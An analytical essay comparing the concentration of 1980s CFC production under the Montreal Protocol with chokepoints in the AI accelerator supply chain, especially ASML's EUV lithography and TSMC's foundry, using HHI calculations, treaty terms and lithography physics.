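# Chipmaking chokepoints compared with the CFC producers of the 1980s

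## How concentrated CFC production was, and how concentration is counted

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that chemical companies sold from the 1930s onwards as refrigerants, aerosol propellants, foam-blowing agents and solvents. They damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them in a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. A common explanation of why the treaty could work is that a small group of companies made most of the world's CFCs, so few firms and few governments had to agree. People make a similar argument about AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models, because one, two or three companies supply nearly everybody at some stages of their manufacture. Whether any of these stages is as concentrated as CFC production was depends on how many firms and states would have to agree, and on how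 long those numbers stay small. The comparison also needs figures for CFCs, because "a small group of companies" describes the American market of the 1980s fairly well but the world market only loosely.

### The chemicals and the treaty

CFCs were popular because they were cheap, non-toxic and stable, but their stability also let them build up in the air. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured trace amounts of CFCs in the air and concluded that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of the largest producer's part in the treaty, describes what followed. In 1974 Molina and Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, proposed that the molecules drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen and is not used up, so a single atom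 can destroy a large number of ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. For a decade the expected losses were gradual and their size was disputed. Then in 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which no model had predicted.

*International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989), a government laboratory's report for the US Department of Energy, sets out the terms of the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987. The treaty covered five CFCs (numbers 11, 12, 113, 114 and 115) and three halons, which are related chemicals for fighting fires. Each party had to hold its production and consumption of the five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut them to 80% of that level by July 1993 and 50% by July 1998. For halons, the treaty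 required only a freeze, starting in 1992.

The limits applied to a country's total CFC output, with each compound weighted by its ozone depletion potential. This measures how much ozone a kilogram of a substance destroys compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. The weights were 1.0 for CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114, 0.8 for CFC-113 and 0.6 for CFC-115. Companies could therefore make more of one compound and less of another, as long as the weighted total fell. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so nobody had to track what buyers did with the chemicals. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay compliance for ten years.

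### Counting firms and counting states

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To calculate it, take each firm's market share in percentage points, square it, and add the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly has an HHI of 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms has an HHI close to 0. Four firms with a quarter of the market each give 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI. An HHI of 2,500 is equivalent to four equal firms, and an HHI of 5,000 to two. Squaring gives most of the weight to large firms, so missing data on small ones has little effect. Omitting a firm with 1% of the market changes the HHI by about one point. When two firms with percentage shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by 2ab.

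The HHI doesn't measure how many firms a treaty would need to include. Suppose one firm has half of a market and fifty others have 1% each. The HHI is 2,550, equivalent to just under four equal firms, yet an agreement meant to cover 90% of supply would need the large firm and forty of the small ones. The number of necessary firms is the size of the smallest set of firms that covers a stated share of supply. It can be found by ranking the firms by size and adding their shares, starting with the largest, until the total reaches the target. Any such count should state the target, because the number of firms depends on it.

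The number of necessary states is the smallest number of governments that together have legal power over the stated share of supply. It can be smaller or larger than the number of firms. Four Japanese companies made CFCs in 1981, all under one government. DuPont, the American industry leader, had plants under at least five governments. A treaty that limits production country by country has to include the governments where the plants are located. The parent company's nationality helps only to the extent that the company is willing to act on its own.

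### The producers in the world as a whole

The best list of CFC makers comes from the industry. Producers sent their figures to an accounting firm, which published the totals but not the individual returns. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) lists the twenty companies behind the totals for the two most common CFCs. One of them, Union Carbide, had stopped production in 1977 and was listed for its earlier sales. Of the nineteen still producing, five had their head offices in the United States: DuPont, Allied Chemical, Pennwalt, Kaiser, and Essex Chemical, which sold CFCs under the name Racon. Four were Japanese. France, West Germany and Britain had two each, and the Netherlands, Italy, Canada and Australia had one each.

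The listed companies were based in nine countries, but their plants were more widely spread. Their subsidiaries and joint ventures also reported production from Spain, Greece, Mexico, Brazil, Argentina and Venezuela, and Britain's ICI had an African affiliate. Du Pont Canada is listed separately from its parent, and counting the two together leaves eighteen corporate groups.

The Association's list did not include Soviet, East European and Indian producers, whose output it estimated separately. In 1981 the listed companies made 632.6 million pounds of CFC-11 and 774.5 million pounds of CFC-12, or 1,407 million pounds together. In the same tables, the Association estimated that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe made 264 million pounds and India about 3 million. Unlisted producers therefore made 267 million of the world's 1,674 million pounds, or 16%.

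Most of that 16% rests on an assumption about Soviet growth. The Soviet Union published its CFC production only for 1968 to 1975, when it grew by 18% a year. The Association carried that growth rate forward to 1981, put Eastern Europe at 15% of the Soviet figure, and put China at zero. If Soviet and East European output had stopped growing after 1975, the outsiders' share in 1981 would have been under 7%. At half the assumed growth rate, it would have been between 10% and 11%. The assumed growth could not have continued for long, because another five years at 18% would have put Soviet and East European output in 1986 at about 274,000 tonnes, well above American output of the same two chemicals. The Association later stopped estimating. *Background Factual Papers on Current Production Capacity, Use, Emissions, Trade*, the overview paper that the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP)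 prepared for its 1986 treaty workshop, reported no Soviet figure after 1975 and said only that the industry's returns probably covered more than 80% of world production. UNEP had asked more than 170 governments and other bodies for data and received eighteen replies.

McDonald gives the reporting companies' output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by region for 1986, the Protocol's baseline year. Plants in the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, made 372,000 tonnes, half of the total. American plants made 238,000 tonnes, a little under a third, and plants elsewhere made 139,000, of which Japan accounted for about 73,000. Output in the rest of the world grew by 36% between 1986 and 1987, much faster than in the EEC or the United States.

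According to a study that the US government submitted to UNEP, the United States made more than 70% of the world's CFCs in the early 1960s and 34% in 1984. UNEP's paper attributes the decline to the American ban on most CFC aerosols, but the ban took effect only in 1978, so it cannot explain the decline over the previous fifteen years. Much of the decline must reflect producers elsewhere building plants for their own growing markets. CFCs were expensive to transport relative to their price, as Maxwell and Briscoe point out, so companies built plants close to their large customers.

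Europe's half of the market was divided among several producers. In *Social and Economic Implications of Controlling the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons*, a study for the European Commission, Kendall, Bevington and Crayston (1978) counted ten producers in five member states: three in West Germany, two each in France, the Netherlands and Britain, and one in Italy. This agrees quite well with the Association's list if we add DuPont's Dutch plant and a third West German producer, whose output a competitor sold. By 1986 Greece and Spain had joined the Community, and seven of its members made CFCs. Kendall and colleagues also explain why nobody has published figures for the individual firms. No country had more than two companies selling CFCs that they made, so each company could have worked out its rival's figures from a national total. The producers therefore agreed to release data only for the Community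 as a whole.

These figures allow a rough count of states. If producers outside the Association's list still made 16% of the world's CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986, world output was about 890,000 tonnes. The EEC made 42% of it, the United States 27%, the Soviet Union perhaps 14% and Japan 8%. The EEC and the United States together made two-thirds, adding Japan brings the total to about 77%, and adding the Soviet Union brings it just past 90%. Article 2 of the Protocol allowed a regional organisation such as the EEC to meet its limits jointly, so three parties were needed to cover three-quarters of supply and four to cover nine-tenths. Counting the seven European producer states separately raises these numbers to nine and ten. An HHI that treats the EEC, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan as single firms is about 2,700, equivalent to 3.7 equal producers.

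### The American producers in 1986

The United States is the only large producer with public figures for each firm. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the Protocol into effect, it gave each company an allowance equal to what it had made in the baseline year. *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations, lists these allowances to the kilogram in a table that is still in force. The table includes four companies for the five CFCs.

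| 1986 baseline, thousand tonnes | DuPont | Allied-Signal | Elf Atochem | LaRoche | Total | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 33.8 | 23.1 | 21.8 | 12.9 | 91.6 | 2,760 |
| CFC-12 | 64.8 | 35.7 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 147.0 | 3,090 |
| CFC-113 | 58.6 | 21.8 | – | – | 80.3 | 6,050 |
| CFC-114 | 4.2 | 1.5 | – | – | 5.7 | 6,130 |
| CFC-115 | 4.2 | – | – | – | 4.2 | 10,000 |
| All five | 165.6 | 82.1 | 52.9 | 28.2 | 328.8 | 3,490 |
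| Share of all five | 50.4% | 25.0% | 16.1% | 8.6% | | |

Squaring the four shares in the last row and adding them gives an index of about 3,490 (2,537 + 623 + 259 + 74), equivalent to 2.9 equal firms. DuPont and Allied-Signal together made three-quarters of American production, and Elf Atochem brought the total to 91%. Weighting each chemical by its ozone depletion potential, as the treaty does, lowers DuPont's share to 49% and the index to about 3,390.

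Concentration varied considerably between the chemicals, which the table does not show. Four firms competed in CFC-11 and CFC-12, which were used in refrigerators, foams and aerosols, and DuPont had about 41% of the combined output. Two firms produced CFC-113, a solvent that electronics makers used to clean circuit boards, and DuPont had 73%. CFC-113 contributed a lot to DuPont's half share of the whole American market.

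The Environmental Protection Agency's *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances* has some chemicals on the wrong lines. The online table lists LaRoche's CFC-11 allowance under CFC-12 and DuPont's CFC-113 allowance under CFC-114, and the printed 2013 volume has the same error. The next table in that volume, which covers consumption allowances, is labelled correctly and lists 12.7 million kilograms of CFC-11 for LaRoche and 49.6 million kilograms of CFC-113 for DuPont. With the rows corrected, American production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986 adds up to 238,600 tonnes, close to the 238,000 that McDonald quotes from European Commission data. With the original labels, the sum is 223,000. The error doesn't affect the firms' totals, because every allowance is listed beside the right company.

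Another problem is that the EPA drew up this version of the table in 1995, after allowances had passed to successor companies. Elf Atochem did not make CFCs in America in 1986. McDonald reports that Atochem bought Racon, the smallest American producer, and that its parent, Elf Aquitaine, made an offer in 1989 for Pennwalt, the third largest. Elf Atochem's allowance is evidently the sum of the two. LaRoche does not appear among the producers of the 1980s either. Its allowance is presumably Kaiser's, since Kaiser is the only producer otherwise unaccounted for in the table. In 1986, then, there were five producers. Splitting Elf Atochem's 16% share into two shares, a and b, lowers the HHI by 2ab, which is at most 130 points. The American HHI for 1986 therefore lies between 3,360 and 3,490, and the effective number of firms stays just under three.

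Imports barely reduced this concentration. The consumption table adds importers, including ICI, Hoechst, Kali-Chemie and a few refrigerant dealers. These importers together held about 3% of the allowances for CFC-11 and CFC-12.

### DuPont's share of the world

No such table exists for the world, so an estimate has to start with the largest firm, DuPont. Maxwell and Briscoe write that in the mid-1970s it had more than half of American and nearly a quarter of world production capacity. When DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* put its CFC sales at $600 million a year, about a fourth of the world's supply. Those sales are 22% of the $2.7 billion annual world market reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming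 Earth's Ozone* (Montague, 1986), from an environmental newsletter, gave a range of 20% to 25%. The newsletter is the weakest of these sources, but its range is probably right.

Production data give a rough check on DuPont's share of the world market. The world made 2.28 billion pounds of CFCs in 1985, or about 1.03 million tonnes, and about 30% of that was American, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, an earlier report of the same announcement. DuPont's American plants made 166,000 tonnes in 1986, which is 16% of the 1985 world total. For a fifth of the world market, DuPont would have needed about 41,000 tonnes from its plants abroad, and for a quarter, about 93,000. Canada's two producers together made only 16,400 tonnes in 1984, so most of DuPont's foreign output would have had to come from the Netherlands and Latin America. It could easily have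 made 41,000 tonnes abroad, but 93,000 seems unlikely. A reasonable estimate of its share in the mid-1980s is therefore about a fifth, perhaps a little more, with a quarter as the upper limit.

DuPont contributes 400 points to the world HHI if its share was 20%, and 625 if it was 25%. The rest depends on how the other producers divided the remaining share. If the seventeen other groups on the Association's list had all been the same size, the index would be 400 + 80²/17, or about 780, with DuPont at 20%, and about 960 with DuPont at 25%. At the other extreme, the index cannot have been above 2,500, the value for four firms with 25% each, because no other firm was larger than DuPont.

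That upper limit is much too high, given ten producers in the EEC and four in Japan. A more realistic concentrated case has DuPont at 25%, two others at 15% each (the Soviet state could be one), Allied at about 8%, based on its American plants, and the other 37% spread evenly over fourteen firms. This gives an HHI of about 1,240. The world HHI for CFCs was therefore probably between 800 and 1,250, equivalent to eight to thirteen equal firms. Maxwell and Briscoe's figure of "fewer than half a dozen major producers" is too low as a count of the firms that supplied the chemicals, though it may well be a fair description of the companies that mattered in the negotiations.

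The world CFC industry was only moderately concentrated by firm, but considerably more concentrated by government if the EEC acted as one. The American industry was highly concentrated by either measure.

DuPont could not have stopped the use of CFCs by refusing to sell them. Its American plants made 99,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986. European rules had capped the EEC's capacity for the same two chemicals at 480,000 tonnes a year since 1980, and the EEC produced 372,000 tonnes in 1986, so more than 100,000 tonnes of capacity stood idle. On paper, and leaving aside the cost of shipping, European producers could have replaced everything DuPont sold from its American plants for refrigerators, foams and aerosols. DuPont's size gave it great influence over the other producers, including when it came round to supporting international limits in 1986, but only a joint limit could have stopped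 the use of CFCs.

### Why the treaty aimed at producers, and who had to join

McDonald explains that the limits were placed on production and trade because the users of CFCs and halons were too scattered for any agency to monitor. Less than 2% of these chemicals escaped into the air at the factory, and nearly all the rest escaped during use, testing and disposal. Of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the Association's members sold in 1981, 35% went into aerosol cans, 31% into refrigeration and air conditioning, and 29% into plastic foams. Kendall and colleagues counted about 1.9 billion aerosol cans filled in the EEC in 1977, by an industry with about 43,000 workers. Making CFCs and running the processes that depended directly on them employed about 2,300. By limiting production, a government could regulate a handful of plants instead of every company that filled aerosol cans and everyone who repaired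 refrigerators.

A weakness of limiting production was that it did not affect CFCs already sold. By 1981, more than a billion kilograms of CFC-11 and CFC-12, over a year and a half of world production, had yet to leak out of refrigerators, foams and other products. A limit on new production could only stop that stock from growing.

Countries could choose how to meet the limits. The United States allocated allowances to producers and importers. Japan licensed production and trade and required users to cut emissions, and Canada proposed bans on particular products. The EEC had an easier start than the United States because half of its CFC-11 and CFC-12 still went into aerosols, where substitutes were cheap and well known. The United States had already made that cut in 1978. To the extent that the treaty relied on concentration, it was concentration among producers, and governments still had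 many different problems to solve among users.

The rule for bringing the Protocol into force used yet another count. At least eleven states had to ratify it, and they had to represent at least two-thirds of world consumption. The consumption requirement was the harder one to meet. American consumption of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986, calculated from the EPA's allowances, was about 240,000 tonnes, and McDonald puts the EEC's at 259,000. Those are 27% and 29% of a world total of about 890,000 tonnes. If either had stayed out, the treaty would have needed nearly every other consumer to reach two-thirds, and if both had, it could not have entered into force.

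The EEC and the United States together were not enough either, at 56%. Adding Japan's 68,000 tonnes brings the share to about 64%, just short of the two-thirds threshold. That shortfall depends on the guess about the Soviet Union. If Soviet and Eastern European output had stayed at its 1975 level, the world total would have been smaller, and the three would have had slightly more than two-thirds. The calculation also leaves out CFC-113 and the halons, for which there is no comparable world figure. Under either assumption about Soviet output, the rule meant that the treaty could not bind a few willing countries while most of the market remained outside. Enough states ratified late in 1988, and the Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989.

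The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join. Within a year of its entry into force, parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could no longer export to them. The parties were also to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and ban their import from non-parties a year later. They were then to consider doing the same for goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, which might have included televisions and computers. A non-party could still build its own CFC plant, as China and India would show, though the treaty discouraged parties from selling it the technology. But it would lose the largest export markets for whatever it made with the CFCs. The threat worked because the parties were also the main customers, and it would have been much weaker if CFCs had been made in a few countries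 and bought mainly in others.

### The steps in making an AI chip

Making an AI accelerator also depends on few companies, but they do different jobs in sequence, whereas the CFC producers all did the same job. Each step with its own suppliers is a layer of the supply chain. A layer is a chokepoint when it has so few suppliers that refusal by one or a few of them stops everything that depends on it. The chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to project the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) method can produce finer patterns than it was built for if the manufacturer exposes the wafer several times, but this costs more. Companies such as Nvidia, with its GPUs, and Google, with its TPUs, design the processors. The designer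 sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, which for the most advanced processors is usually TSMC in Taiwan. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. In advanced packaging, a factory joins the processor and the memory into one accelerator. TSMC calls its version of this step CoWoS. The finished accelerators go into servers in data centres, where they join the installed stock of chips already in use.

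## The case for lithography machines

On concentration alone, ASML is a stronger chokepoint than any CFC producer was. No other company makes EUV machines, so the HHI for EUV lithography is 10,000, compared with perhaps 800 to 1,250 for the world CFC industry and under 3,500 for the American one. An agreement to limit EUV machines would need to involve only one company, which has its main campus at Veldhoven in the Netherlands and exports under Dutch licences.

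Authors who write about AI supply chains usually make a weaker claim, that EUV is one bottleneck among several. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares market concentration across the layers of the chain using the HHI. EUV machines rank highest, but advanced packaging scores 8,100 and Chinese-dominated gallium production 9,804. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication as steps that a few firms dominate. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, lists manufacturing equipment alongside semiconductors, cloud services, energy and specialised knowledge. To single out ASML as the counterpart of the CFC makers, one has to show that chipmakers can neither replace its machines nor do without them.

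The argument about replacement is very strong. DuPont had European rivals with idle plants, but ASML has no rival and no spare capacity. In October 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand, and that some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030 (International Business Times, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). Planned supply already included a large expansion. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, which together would be a 69% increase.

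### How an EUV machine makes and focuses its light

A lithography machine shines light through a blueprint called a mask, or bounces light off it, and focuses a shrunken image onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. It prints one small area, then moves the wafer and prints the next. The chipmaker then develops the coating, etches the exposed pattern into the material underneath, strips off the remaining coating and starts on the next layer. A wafer can take up to six months to get through the hundreds of steps involved, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report.

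How fine a pattern the machine can print depends on a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the smallest feature. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. k₁ covers the other factors engineers can improve, such as the shape of the illumination. For a dense pattern of lines printed in one exposure, k₁ cannot go below 0.25. Putting that limit into the formula gives the narrowest lines each type of machine could print this way.

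| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Finest lines in one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm |

Immersion machines keep a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture. Real machines fall somewhat short of these limits, but the gap between the first two rows explains why chipmakers wanted EUV.

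No lamp or ordinary laser produces enough light at 13.5 nanometres, so the machine makes it from tin. A generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber. A laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a much stronger pulse turns the disc into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose many of their electrons and radiate extreme-ultraviolet light. A curved mirror, the collector, focuses this light at the point where it enters the rest of the machine.

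Air and glass both absorb light of this wavelength, so the whole path has to be in a vacuum and the machine needs mirrors instead of lenses. Even the mask is a mirror. A plain metal surface would reflect almost nothing, so each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, a few nanometres thick, whose weak reflections add up. The best mirrors still lose about 30% of the light, so less than 3% (0.7¹⁰) is left after ten reflections.

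These losses explain much of the difficulty. A dim source requires a long exposure for each wafer, and a slow machine is too expensive to use however well it prints. For years the sources were far too weak for a factory. ASML introduced its standard EUV platform in 2013 and shipped the first system for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. In April 2025 it demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, which it says took 25 years of engineering. The machine also needs mirrors with surfaces accurate to less than the width of an atom, and it has to position each wafer to within about a nanometre while processing 220 wafers an hour.

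A rival would have to solve all of these problems at once, because a good source is useless with poor mirrors. Nikon, the Japanese company that led the lithography market before ASML, built experimental EUV machines in the 2000s and then gave up. Sastry and colleagues estimate that EUV took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. ASML's research budget grew every year from €2.0 billion in 2019 to €4.7 billion in 2025. It totaled €23 billion over those seven years, though this covers all of the company's products. An imitator who matched today's machines would then have to match the high-NA generation, which took ASML almost ten years and which it expects to enter high-volume manufacturing in 2027.

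### The suppliers inside the machine

ASML buys about 80% of its materials, by cost, from some 5,100 outside suppliers. A few of the essential parts have only one supplier. Zeiss SMT, a German company in which ASML owns a minority stake, makes the mirrors. Trumpf, also German, makes the carbon dioxide laser that strikes the tin. The light source comes from Cymer in San Diego, which ASML bought in 2013.

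The Netherlands could limit EUV production alone by controlling the finished machines. If the Dutch government refused, Germany or the United States could still halt the supply by withholding mirrors, lasers or light sources. The CFC treaty had no similar backup. Companies made CFCs from common industrial chemicals, so a government that stayed outside the treaty could keep its plants running without specialized foreign suppliers.

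The same dependence makes the layer fragile. A fire at a mirror factory could restrict production as much as a treaty could, at least for a while, so governments that value their chip supply have good reason to want a second source.

### Customers and machines already sold

ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, including four high-NA machines, up from 44 in 2024, according to *Financial performance*, part of its annual report. These figures count a machine when ASML books the revenue, which may be some time after it leaves the factory. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports 17 more sales in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, an average of about €240 million each.

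ASML's yearly sales from 2018 through 2025 add up to roughly 300 EUV machines. This total is an estimate of the installed base, because it omits a few earlier machines and doesn't subtract any that customers have retired. Retirements are probably rare, since ASML says about 95% of all the systems it sold in the last thirty years are still in use.

Very few companies own these machines. heise online's *Lithography systems* lists TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as chipmakers that order from ASML based on long-term demand, and the same five are the main buyers of EUV machines. TSMC and Samsung committed to the high-NA machines in the third quarter of 2026. Taiwan accounted for 32% of ASML's equipment sales in that quarter, South Korea for 31%, China for 23% and the United States for 13%. China's share consisted of DUV and other equipment because export controls keep EUV machines out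 of the country.

Lithography machines look easier to monitor than CFCs, whose users were too numerous to watch. Only a handful of users have EUV machines, which are the size of a bus and sit in factories at well-known locations, so inspectors could count nearly all of them.

Chipmakers also depend on ASML after they buy its machines. An EUV machine runs around the clock, and some of its parts wear out quickly. Tin gradually dirties the collector mirror, for example, which then has to be replaced. ASML stations support engineers near its customers' factories and supplies the spare parts, many of which nobody else makes. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of the company's sales. They brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about €400 million more than ASML had forecast, because demand for upgrades was strong.

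A treaty that capped sales of lithography machines but ignored upgrades would still allow chip output to grow. In 2025 ASML brought machines already in customers' factories up to the full speed of its newest standard model, which raised chip output without new machines.

How quickly an EUV factory would fail without ASML is uncertain, since no chipmaker is publicly known to have had to run one that way. The best evidence comes from much older machines. Nearly all of ASML's PAS 5500 machines, introduced in the early 1990s, still work, but ASML has had to run a special programme to keep them going until at least 2035 because suppliers had stopped supporting some parts, electronics had become obsolete and experienced engineers were retiring. ASML's staff redesigned components and reverse-engineered parts of the company's own product. Old machines evidently need continuing support, but the programme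 also suggests that skilled engineers can remake parts without the original supplier. A chipmaker that ASML had cut off would certainly try. It might succeed with a 1990s machine, but with an EUV source and its mirrors it would face many of the problems that defeated Nikon.

CFC makers had a much weaker hold over their customers. A leaking air conditioner needed topping up, but any producer's CFC-12 would do.

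### Printing without EUV

The case for ASML is weaker on whether chipmakers need EUV. They use it only for the finest layers of a chip. DUV machines print most layers, even in the most advanced processors, and can print the finest ones too if the chipmaker pays more.

Chipmakers can produce denser patterns than a machine can print in one exposure. One way is to split the pattern between two or more masks. The chipmaker prints every second line, etches it, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in between. Another way needs fewer exposures. The chipmaker prints coarse lines, deposits a thin film on both sides of each and removes the original lines, leaving twice as many narrow ones. Doing this twice gives four times as many, so an immersion machine that can print 36-nanometre lines in a single exposure can reach about 9 nanometres, slightly finer than the limit for one exposure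 on a standard EUV machine. This works best for regular, parallel lines, and the chipmaker needs further exposures to cut them into the shapes of a circuit.

Each extra exposure adds cost because it requires another round of coating, printing, developing and etching, and usually another mask. An immersion machine exposes about 300 wafers an hour, so four exposures take 48 seconds per wafer. An EUV machine exposes 220 wafers an hour, so a single exposure takes about 16 seconds. The four immersion exposures therefore take roughly three times as much machine time, not counting the additional etching and deposition.

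Repeated passes also lower the yield, the share of chips that work, because each pass has to line up with the earlier ones and can introduce defects. Suppose that every pass spoils 2% of the chips and that a design has ten fine layers. One EUV pass per layer would leave 82% of the chips working (0.98¹⁰), while four DUV passes per layer would leave 45% (0.98⁴⁰). The real loss depends on the factory, and a good one will do much better than this, but small differences in the loss per pass grow quickly over forty passes.

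ASML likewise lists fewer masks, fewer steps and better yield as the advantages of EUV. It has an interest in selling EUV machines, but it also sells the immersion machines they are compared with, so its bias is probably modest. Sastry and colleagues mention in a footnote that some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV, though significantly less efficiently.

Chipmakers could manage without EUV for at least one generation of AI accelerators. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process, which reached volume production in 2018, did not use it. TSMC used that process to make Nvidia's A100, the 2020 accelerator on which companies trained many of the early large language models. More recent processes have smaller features and more fine layers, so the penalty for doing without EUV is larger now. Still, a refusal to sell EUV machines would make AI chips slower and more expensive,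 but it would not stop chipmakers from producing them.

A limit on lithography would therefore have to include DUV, where ASML has competitors. The Japanese company Nikon sells immersion machines as well as simpler ones. Canon, also Japanese, sells the older types, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment sells less advanced machines, mainly within China. Only ASML and Nikon are established suppliers of immersion machines, the type that matters for fine patterns. They are under different governments, and ASML has by far the larger share. If Nikon had a tenth of the immersion market, the HHI would be 8,200, still far above the CFC industry's.

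The more serious difficulty is the number of DUV machines already in use. ASML recorded sales of 653 in 2024 and 2025 alone, more than twice the number of EUV machines it has made since 2018. The most advanced DUV machines are in factories in several countries, including China, and many predate any licensing rules. ASML and Nikon could refuse to sell or service immersion machines, but they could not recall the ones they had already sold.

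### A monopoly on a tool

Even with DUV included, ASML's position differs from DuPont's because DuPont sold the harmful substance itself. Each kilogram it did not make eventually meant one less kilogram in the air. A lithography machine does no comparable harm. It prints chips for years, and some of them go into AI accelerators.

A limit on sales of lithography machines would act slowly because the machines last for decades. The roughly 300 EUV machines in use at the end of 2025 equalled about six years of sales at that year's rate. If ASML had then stopped selling them but kept servicing the old ones, chipmakers would have kept all their existing capacity. A 50% cut in sales, matching the cut to CFCs in the original Montreal Protocol, would still have let the number of machines grow by about 8% a year (24 on top of 300). Only withdrawing service would shrink that number. By contrast, the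 stock of CFCs in refrigerators and foams was much smaller relative to yearly output, and it leaked away.

ASML also has no control over what its customers print. EUV machines make the processors in phones and laptops as well as those in AI accelerators, and 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from memory makers. If the number of machines were frozen, chipmakers could move capacity from phones to AI, and they would if AI companies paid more. AI chip production might then keep rising for years despite the freeze, while phone buyers bore much of the cost. A limit on CFC output, by contrast, applied only to the harmful product.

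A tax on machines would do even less than a limit. Akimitsu points out that a rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the final product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. His main example is gallium, but the same reasoning applies to lithography. ASML's sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion, or about 5% of world chip sales by the company's own market figures. If its prices doubled and chipmakers passed on the whole increase, chips would cost roughly 5% more on average, which would hardly discourage anyone from buying AI accelerators. Akimitsu concludes that a chokepoint of this kind threatens its customers through lost supply. A treaty would therefore have to set quantities, as the Montreal Protocol did.

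There are precedents for controlling what goes into a dangerous product. Sastry and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which regulates the precursor chemicals used to make chemical weapons, and the controls on nuclear materials. But precursors and uranium are ingredients, not equipment like lithography machines, and a factory that runs out of them has to stop. ASML's counterpart in the 1980s would have been an engineering firm that built CFC plants, if there had been only one such firm. The Montreal Protocol also discouraged technology sales, but only as a supplement to its limits on production.

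*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would limit the computing power used to train AI models. Governments would enforce the limits by locating AI chips and monitoring their use. The treaty's measures against the spread of the technology to countries outside the agreement include export controls on chipmaking inputs.

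## The case for the leading-edge foundry and chip packaging

TSMC's plants resemble the CFC plants of the 1980s more closely than ASML's factory does, because they make the product that a treaty would limit. TSMC makes the processors for nearly every large accelerator designer outside China, and it assembles most of the finished accelerators too. Unlike ASML, it also knows which chips are for AI, because a foundry has the complete design of every chip before production starts. A government could limit how many accelerators TSMC makes, much as the American government limited how many kilograms of CFCs DuPont could make. A cut would also take effect fairly quickly because, as Scher and colleagues point out, AI chips typically last only a few years.

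### What a foundry does and what "leading edge" covers

A designer such as Nvidia or AMD sends the foundry a file that describes every layer of a chip's circuit, and the foundry makes the masks and finished wafers from it. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), a plant for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars, and its owner then needs specialised know-how to tune the process until enough of the chips work.

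"Leading edge" has no fixed meaning. Foundries name each generation of their technology in nanometres, but the names no longer describe the size of every feature (Market Business News, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). TSMC (2026) defines its "advanced technologies" as 7 nanometres and below, which is a broad definition, since the 7-nanometre process dates from 2018. These technologies accounted for 77% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 79% in the third.

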